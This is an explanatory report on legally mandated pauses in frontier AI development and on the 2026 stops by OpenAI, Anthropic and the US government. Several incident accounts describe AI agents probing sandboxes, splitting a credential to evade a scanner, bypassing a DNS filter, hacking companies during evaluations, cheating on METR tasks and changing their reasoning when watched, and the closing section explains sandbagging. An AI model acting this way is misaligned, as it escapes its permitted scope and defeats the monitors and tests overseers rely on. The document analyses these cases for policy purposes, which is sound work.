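# Mandatory pauses in AI development after a dangerous capability is found, and who pays for the delay

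## What a mandatory pause is

A mandatory pause in AI development is any legally required stop in developing, using or releasing an AI model. In the central case, the stop follows a finding that the model has a dangerous capability, meaning that it could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by carrying out cyberattacks. The requirement would apply mainly to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify these by the amount of computation used in training. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

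Findings of this kind come from dangerous-capability evaluations, in which evaluators try to get a model to do the harmful thing or some harmless part of it. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave an example in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). To test whether a model could copy itself and gather resources, evaluators might check whether it can set up a bitcoin wallet or solve a captcha. Schuett conceded that such a test is "somewhat subjective".

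A pause costs money even when everyone agrees that it was right. Chips may sit idle, a product may miss its release date, or a competitor may catch up. The law can help determine who bears that loss.

### From a fixed stop to a conditional one

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Institute had collected 27,565 signatures by early May. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. AI development in general would continue, including work on making existing systems safer.

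The six-month pause proposed in the letter never happened, and it would not have depended on any test result. A lab would have had to stop even if its next model turned out to be harmless, and six months might have been far too short for a dangerous one.

A month later Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts about a conditional version. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) They invited 92 people, mostly from AI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 answered. Of those, 47 (92 percent) agreed, 38 of them strongly, that labs "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, gives the figure as 93 percent, probably from adding two rounded shares.

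This figure is less reliable than it looks. The researchers selected people with a record in AI safety and governance, left "sufficiently" undefined, and suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement across the whole survey. Lab staff, who would have to do the pausing, also agreed less strongly than everyone else, averaging 1.36 against 1.91 on a scale from −2 to 2, though the gap was not statistically significant. And the statement was about what labs should do, so it is weak evidence of support for a legal duty.

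Sixteen organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed a set of safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they are to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. This conditional stop is quite strict as written, but the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

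### What a stop can reach

A mandatory pause may cover only some kinds of development work. A frontier project usually goes through pretraining, post-training, internal use and release, and these stages overlap a good deal.

In pretraining, the developer starts with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. The developer has it predict the next fragment of text across a very large amount of writing and code, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Pretraining is technically fairly easy to halt because engineers save copies along the way and can later restart from the latest one. An authority could stop the run in progress, forbid the next one, or both. Alaga and Schuett want developers to do both after a failed evaluation, and note that a developer can prepare by lining up other projects for the idle computers.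 But evidence is limited at this stage, because a half-trained model does not yet show what later training will bring out.

Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is based on human ratings; for code or mathematics, a program can often check the answer. During post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, refuse some of them, and work through long tasks by itself, so new abilities can appear well after pretraining has ended. The FRONTIER Act accounts for this by counting the computing power used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement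 learning would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and cross the Act's threshold.

Internal use often begins before any customer sees the model. Staff have it write code, run experiments and perhaps help build its successor. A stop that applies only at release doesn't cover this use, even though an unreleased model can still break out of a test environment and a thief can still steal its weights. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues gave only lukewarm support to the statement that labs should treat internal deployments like external ones, with a mean score of 0.97. The bill goes further, since an emergency order could cover development, deployment or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

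A developer can release a model to different degrees, by offering it to a few testers, selling access through an app or a programming interface, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. The developer can withdraw access that runs through its own servers but can't recall published weights, so Alaga and Schuett would have developers in their scheme keep frontier weights unpublished.

During a pause, the developer can still isolate the model, tighten security, run more tests and try to work out why the model failed. Alaga and Schuett say it should do all of these. They also favor holding back publication of related research, but are less certain about halting the research itself.

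Alaga and Schuett want the developer to stop fine-tuning and RLHF on a model that has failed its tests. They also want the developer to use the pause to make the model safer, and the methods they name include fine-tuning and RLHF. These demands are compatible only if the rule distinguishes training by its purpose. A ban on all training would keep the developer from fixing the problem. If the order exempts safety training, an inspector must be able to identify it, which is hard because, from outside, a run that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests looks much like any other training run.

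The model's weights still exist during a pause, and Alaga and Schuett accept that a model might already be so dangerous that halting its training would not be enough.

### Capability, risk and incident

A capability is something a model can do. A risk depends on both the capability and the circumstances, which include who can access the model, what safeguards it has, and how well they work. An incident is an event that has happened.

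If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, the risk may be tolerable when a dozen vetted defenders use it on an isolated network. If the developer publishes the weights, the risk is much larger, though the capability is the same. An incident would be a real break-in. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) recounts one from the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Incidents do not track capability very closely, because a middling model with careless settings can cause one, while a formidable model used carefully may never do so.

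The founding texts differ on what should halt work. The 2023 survey statement is about capabilities. The Seoul companies promised to weigh capabilities, context and the strength of their safeguards, so their promise is about risk. Governments at the same summit chose something in between. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations undertake to work out when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations", which amounts to assessing the risk without safeguards. The FRONTIER Act has separate rules for incidents and risks. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, while an imminent catastrophic risk could lead to suspension.

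Whether the rule is based on capability or risk determines what a developer can do to end a pause. Under a pure capability rule, better safeguards don't end the pause, because the model still has the dangerous capability. The developer has to remove that capability or wait for the rule to change. Under a risk rule, the developer can end the pause by improving its safeguards, which also gives it a reason to have them ready before the test. But a risk rule is harder to apply, because someone must judge whether the safeguards would hold against people trying to defeat them. Alaga and Schuett combine the two approaches, so that a failed capability test starts the pause and adequate precautions help to end it.

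### Forms and scope

A self-imposed pause is one that a developer chooses without being legally required to, as with some of the pauses in 2026. It can start within hours because the developer needs nobody's permission, and the developer can end it just as quickly.

A stop order comes from an authority and targets a named developer and model. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is an example. The Secretary of Commerce could "suspend or restrict" work on a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, WLRN reports. The power to "restrict" may matter as much as the power to "suspend", since it would let the Secretary cut off outside users without stopping laboratory work.

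A waiting period is a fixed delay at a set point in every project, such as between the end of training and release, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, comes close to this. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full public release. Companies may decline. A compulsory waiting period would be predictable, so developers could build it into their schedules, but it would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

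A moratorium applies to a whole class of developers or activities. The Future of Life Institute proposed one as a fallback in 2023. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing and deploying "superintelligence AI", which they define partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. A permanent ban is not a pause in the usual sense, but it would stop some of the same work.

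The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain methods for suspending those systems or shutting them down. It would not require developers to use these methods, but a stop order might have little effect without them.

The scope of a pause is a separate choice from its form. If an order covers a single model, the developer can train a near-copy under another name. Alaga and Schuett would therefore extend the pause to similar models, judged by features such as architecture, size, training data or computing power, though they don't specify how similar the models must be. An order covering everything a developer does would prevent this, but it would also shut down projects that nobody has found fault with. An industry-wide pause keeps competitors from using the delay to get ahead, but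 it also halts firms whose own models have failed no test. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing falls between a developer-wide and an industry-wide pause, since one developer's failed test would lead the others to pause work on similar models only.

### Who might pay, and for what kind of pause

The developer is the first to bear the loss from a stop. Alaga and Schuett think pausing could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue and weaken its market position. Unless a rule shifts the loss, it stays with the developer or passes to the shareholders and lenders who funded the chips, who then get a later or smaller return. The public can also bear some of the loss, through taxes if the government compensates the developer, and less visibly by waiting longer for whatever good the model would have done. Neither the 2023 letter nor the Seoul text contains a rule for dividing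 the loss.

It seems natural to divide the cost of a pause differently depending on whether the danger was real. A pause proves justified if, without it, the model would have contributed to severe harm. It is a false alarm if the model never had the dangerous capability. It is also a false alarm if the evaluators correctly identified the capability but the authority misjudged the risk, because existing safeguards would have held.

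A false alarm need not be anyone's mistake. An official who evacuates a town before a storm that then turns out to sea has probably acted well on the evidence available, and the same can be true of an official who orders a pause. The larger difficulty is telling whether an alarm was false, because a pause that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was justified. More testing during the pause may settle whether the model had the dangerous ability, but nobody may ever learn whether someone would have used it. A law that pays developers only for false alarms would have to specify who decides whether an alarm was false, and how sure they need to be.

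## Pauses that have already happened

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether a warning was serious enough to stop work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed frontier work at least eight times between them. The US government forced one halt, which covered two models Anthropic had already released.

### What the developers' policies promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in place since December 2023, sets capability thresholds in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The highest level is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it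 can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

Both tests concern what the model can do, regardless of the safeguards around it. Sources differ on what OpenAI must do next. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI must slow development until the right safeguards are in place. OpenAI's own wording in *Path to Astra* (2026) is milder still, requiring stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development and before release. On that reading, OpenAI would only have to stop the parts of the work that fall short of those safeguards.

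Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised not to release a model it found too risky until the safeguards were ready, and to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without fully keeping its promise to define level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that its newer policy contained capability thresholds for level 4, but Obsolete found that the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised.

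A larger change came with version 3 of the policy, effective February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Next Web also counts this as a weakening of the safety pledge. Such a lead may be rare. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

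Google DeepMind and Meta have published similar policies. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" and said that if a model approached one before the safeguards were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold or take other precautions. Meta made a stricter written commitment in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, saying it would stop developing a model that reached Meta's own critical level if it could not reduce the risk. All four policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own, as Anthropic did.

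### OpenAI

The first of OpenAI's pauses affected a model that only some of its staff could use. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had credited it with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems caused by the model's persistence. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and was told to post the results only to the company's chat system. The benchmark's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained an access credential, so the model split the credential in two and had the program reassemble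 it later.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after these and similar incidents. It then built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time, and tested it by replaying situations where the model had misbehaved. The monitor still missed some actions, all of which OpenAI judged low-severity, and the company restored limited access. It has not disclosed how long the pause lasted.

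The stop in July was much bigger. It came after OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation earlier that month and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in sealed-off software environments. It soon restored the service with heavy restrictions. It also paused inference (running trained models) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

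The best-known part of this stop was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, which OpenAI announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place. If that hold began on July 20, which OpenAI has not confirmed, it lasted 39 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

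OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra, its next big model. According to Forlini, it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in September the company said it had paused for two weeks after the break-in to harden its training systems, and the timing supports this account.

Fortune (2026) reported on July 25 that AI safety experts thought the models behind the break-in might already have reached Critical, the category at which OpenAI's own policy called for a pause. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and also decided that one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged one level below it, at High. That rating is consistent with one test in the definition, the ability to attack many hardened systems, because one break-in doesn't prove that ability. The rating is harder to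 justify under the other test, a novel attack carried out from start to finish, unless Hugging Face was not a hardened target.

The company said that the new security work had "incurred great cost" and delayed frontier research, but gave no total. Experts told Forlini's magazine that the computing for the investigation of the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate doesn't show what the pause cost. Monitoring adds a lasting expense, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 percent of the inference computing that it monitors.

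The one clear case of a pause after a capability finding involved OpenAI's model Astra. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the Trump administration of the delay. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move into more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety research first.

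OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that indicate how much this slowed the company down. In the week after August 7, the computing that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by roughly 2 percent. If Astra-class work had been using 100 units, it lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. A gain of 50 units is 17.2 percent of about 290, so the total went from about 390 units to a little over 380.

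By these figures, the chips were hardly idle. OpenAI interprets them the same way and adds that its researchers reported finding other uses for the computing. But the figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed, and the July restrictions had already changed their baseline. Most of the Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 had gone into testing security and safety improvements.

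Further tests confirmed the finding, and on September 1 OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical. In the same announcement, 25 days after the first warning, it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model in early September, still rated Critical, and at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities (OpenAI, 2026). So although OpenAI's threshold is based on capability alone, the company ended the pause by improving safeguards, as it would under a rule based on risk.

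The next stop came within weeks. On September 20 an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to be offline, with its web requests sent to a stored copy of the internet. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried and failed to query other search engines directly. It then found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which turns web names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would not resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalized the behavior.

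OpenAI then extended the stop to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. "With tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. The pause did not cover less capable models. OpenAI promised to keep the pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

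Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, gives a different background. Condon reports that OpenAI made the decision on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond what their users asked. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different lengths for the pause.

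OpenAI ended its September pause on October 1, when it restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's count of 11 days starts on September 20, when it stopped a single run. If the wider pause began only on September 25, it lasted six days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that frontier training restarted without internet access. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

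During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had just released. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates this to September 28 and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, added that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The researchers were worried about the model's conduct rather than its capabilities.

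### Anthropic

Anthropic's summer pause also followed computer break-ins. On July 30 the company announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. The models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards for the tests.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic described a narrower pause in its own post of August 31. It said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused the higher-risk environments used in reinforcement learning, which would leave other training untouched.

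Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. These staffing changes are about the closest Anthropic has come to disclosing a cost, and it gave no monetary figure for them.

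In mid-August, probably while some of this was going on, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's slowdown, which OpenAI had announced that week. Two weeks later it emerged that Anthropic had been pausing too. This is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement, because a company can decide that no pause is required and still choose one. But anyone relying on the two companies' announcements would have wrongly believed for part of August that only OpenAI had slowed down.

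The delay Anthropic announced on November 30 differs from the other stops because, by the company's account, nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that it may extend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the chief executive's case for slowing down. Lotz reports that Amodei said there had been no security incident and no credible concern about one. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how closely the model behaves as its developers intend.

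During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Separately, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that some launches slipped as a result.

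Anthropic kept releasing models in the months before it announced the release pause, including updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays" but gave no figure.

The explanation for the six weeks is hard to judge. An incident or a failed test would give outsiders something to compare with the company's story, but here they have only its word that it could have started in November. A developer that needed more time for ordinary engineering reasons could describe the delay in the same way. However, Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, and moving over 100 people would be an expensive way to disguise a late project. A capability finding may also have played a part in the delay. Constantin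 points out that, weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, though Amodei does not name this as the reason for the delay. He tied research by AI to a different measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses certain new models to help improve later ones.

Amodei does not consider any of this a pause in AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. That promise is broader and much vaguer than a capability threshold.

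### The one stop that a government ordered

Mint reports that Anthropic received a US government directive concerning Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026. Anthropic had announced both days earlier, and they share the same underlying model. It had released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards, and had given a more limited group Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards.

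The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It was based on export controls, which let the government require a license before a company supplies sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. These controls can also apply within the country. If a company in California lets a foreign national use controlled technology, the law may treat this as an export, known as a deemed export.

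According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards limited its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and someone had apparently found a way past them. Anthropic objected that the issue was narrow and that the company had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to The National Law Review (2026). It also said publicly that it believed the order was a misunderstanding.

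Although the order formally applied only to foreigners, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Sorting users by nationality would have been very hard because many businesses had built the models into their own software, which sends requests on behalf of employees and customers whom Anthropic never sees. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

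On June 30, after 18 days, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic would no longer need an export license. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company promised in return to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models.

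The public record doesn't establish whether this was a false alarm. A US official confirmed that the directive existed, but most of what is known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. The reported terms of the agreement that ended the controls include no finding on whether the jailbreak worked or how much harm it could have done. The government may have overreacted, or it may have secured commitments that Anthropic would not otherwise have made.

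The case is a useful but limited precedent for a mandatory pause. It appears to be the first time the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model, and it showed that an order can take effect within hours. But the order applied to released models, and Anthropic could still train new ones. The part that came closest to restricting development was the ban on access by foreign employees, some of whom may have been using the models in their research.

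### How the stops compare

The developer decided on every stop in this table except the one in the last row.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restart | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Small incidents during internal use | Staff access to the model | Work on other models | Not disclosed | Better safeguards, tested on past cases | None |
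| OpenAI, from July 20 | Hugging Face break-in; later also concern about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for deployment; the largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks; largest run until August 28 | Stronger security and monitoring | "Great cost", no total; monitoring overhead of about 20 percent |
| OpenAI, Astra, from August 7 | Possible Critical cyber capability | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard; other models | Varied by workload; release approved by September 1 | Move to secure environments | No separate figure |
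| OpenAI, September | Agent reached the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Gap closed, more red-teaming | One model's training abandoned; no sum |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behavior in tests | Release of the model | Availability of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during evaluations | External cyber evaluations, some training, new product features | Other training | Several weeks | Security criteria for each reassigned team | About 150 product engineers moved |
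| Anthropic, general releases | Misuse classifiers not good enough | General release of new frontier models | Updates to Mythos and Fable in recent months | Open-ended | Better classifiers | "Costly delays", no figure |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Precaution, by its own account | Start of the next pretraining run | Other research, safety work | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | More than 100 staff moved |
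| US government, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suspected way around safeguards | All customer access to both models | Anthropic's other models | 18 days | Security commitments by Anthropic | None |

Of these nine stops, four followed incidents and only one clearly followed a capability finding. The July stop is a mixed case, because the evidence about Astra arrived when the largest run was already on hold. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved after a finding about its behavior, and the government acted on a suspected weakness in safeguards. Anthropic's two autumn measures were precautions.

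The categories overlap a little, since a break-in is also evidence of what a model can do, but few of the stops look like the conditional pause that experts backed in 2023. More often, the developer learned of the problem because a model had done something it should not have.

None of the pauses halted all frontier development at either company. Axios wrote of the two in September that "neither is stopping." OpenAI's hold on its largest run was also short, lasting at most 39 days, or about a fifth of the six months that the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2023. Anthropic's pretraining delay could last longer, and the two release pauses have no set limit.

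The count covers only pauses that became public, mostly through the companies themselves, so it may miss shorter or more embarrassing ones. Companies have also been slow to disclose the incidents. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026 during a test of its cyber capabilities, KTVU reports, and Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

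## What should trigger a pause

Several of the stops in 2026 followed incidents, and a law could likewise require a stop only after an incident. It could also require one earlier, when tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, when an outside assessor judges the model too risky, or when a project reaches a fixed point such as the end of training.

### Incidents

An incident is the easiest trigger to defend because it doesn't depend on a prediction. The developer may find it in its own logs, or the victim may notice it first. If neither does, months can pass before it becomes known. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins only when it reviewed old evaluation runs, and Google took about four months to disclose Gemini's.

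A law with this trigger therefore needs a duty to report. Amodei wants companies to publicly disclose any serious incident attributed to a new frontier model (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The word "serious" is open to interpretation. OpenAI's long-horizon model got around its sandbox to post test results publicly, but hurt nobody. A strict law would stop the model after such an incident, while a lenient one would stop it only after someone was hurt.

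Waiting to pause until someone is harmed is tolerable only if the first harm is likely to be small. Victims might recover from a break-in but not from an outbreak of an engineered virus, which is the main reason to test models before they cause harm.

### Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Whoever runs the test is the first to know that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Alaga and Schuett would let developers write and run the tests themselves, have outsiders do both, or run tests written by an outside body. They also mention having one developer check another, but note that experts have shown little support for this. The result can arrive in the middle of training, long before an incident could occur. But if only the developer sees it, the authority depends on the developer to report it, and a developer that expects a pause has a reason to test less thoroughly.

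Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive that it should be rare. They think a pause may be appropriate only where remedies after the event would not be enough. They also want to avoid missing dangerous models, which calls for a lower threshold, and they don't settle how to balance the two aims. In 2023 they knew of no formal evaluation for the ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for this kind of ability in 2026. Developers now have such tests, but a legal trigger also needs a reliable way to decide from the results whether a model has crossed the threshold.

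Evaluators start with a harm, such as an attack that cripples a hospital network. They can't let the model attempt it, so they choose tasks that stand in for it, perhaps finding flaws in copies of real software on an isolated machine. They run the model on each task several times, because its performance varies, then score the attempts and combine the scores into one number. If it is above a threshold set beforehand, the model counts as having failed. The choices made at each step can change whether a model fails.

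Evaluators have to decide how to elicit a model's abilities, which means getting it to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a test because it lacked a tool, had too little time, received poor instructions or refused the task, so a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. More effort makes evaluators less likely to miss an ability, but they can't be sure they have done enough, because a determined attacker might later find a better method. They can also overestimate the danger by giving the model expert hints and expensive tools that no plausible attacker would have.

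### One model, three scores

Scoring can matter just as much. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship (METR, 2026). A model with a 50 percent time horizon of ten hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours.

Sol often cheated, getting credit on tasks by using disallowed methods. R&D World reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column below applies a hypothetical legal threshold of 40 hours, about one working week.

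| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Result at a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No pause |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Pause |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated | Pause |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is well beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even with the standard method, an official would struggle to tell whether the model had crossed a 20-hour threshold, because the confidence interval extends well above and below 20 hours.

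The right scoring method depends on the purpose of the measurement. METR's standard method, which counts a cheating attempt as a failure, makes sense for learning whether Sol can do a week of engineering without cheating. A pause law is meant to respond to dangerous capabilities, and finding an unintended way to reach a goal is part of what makes a model dangerous in cybersecurity. A regulator might therefore reasonably want to count some cheating attempts as successes. But counting them all would treat a model that exploited a badly built test as if it had done days of difficult work. A law would have to set the scoring method in advance, because otherwise the developer and the regulator would each argue for the method that suits them after seeing the result.

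The time horizon measures general ability at long software tasks, so a high number does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. A high score on a test for a particular danger does not show this either if the model can get that score without doing what the evaluators intended.

### When the model recognizes the test

Deciding when to pause is also harder if a model can tell a test from ordinary use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognized about half the time that safety researchers were testing it. Researchers also read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer, but Astra wrote much less of it when they told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

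This account is secondhand and comes from an organization arguing for a slowdown. It also concerns good behavior, such as whether the model follows rules when nobody is watching, whereas a capability threshold depends on what the model can do. The corresponding worry for capabilities is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The Astra result shows that the model often had the information it would need to sandbag selectively, but not that it did so.

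A model that deliberately fails tests could score far below its real ability. Suppose a model would succeed on 60 percent of its attempts at a dangerous task, but it recognizes half of its tests and fails those on purpose. Evaluators would then measure a success rate of 30 percent. If the threshold for a pause were 50 percent, the model would not trigger one.

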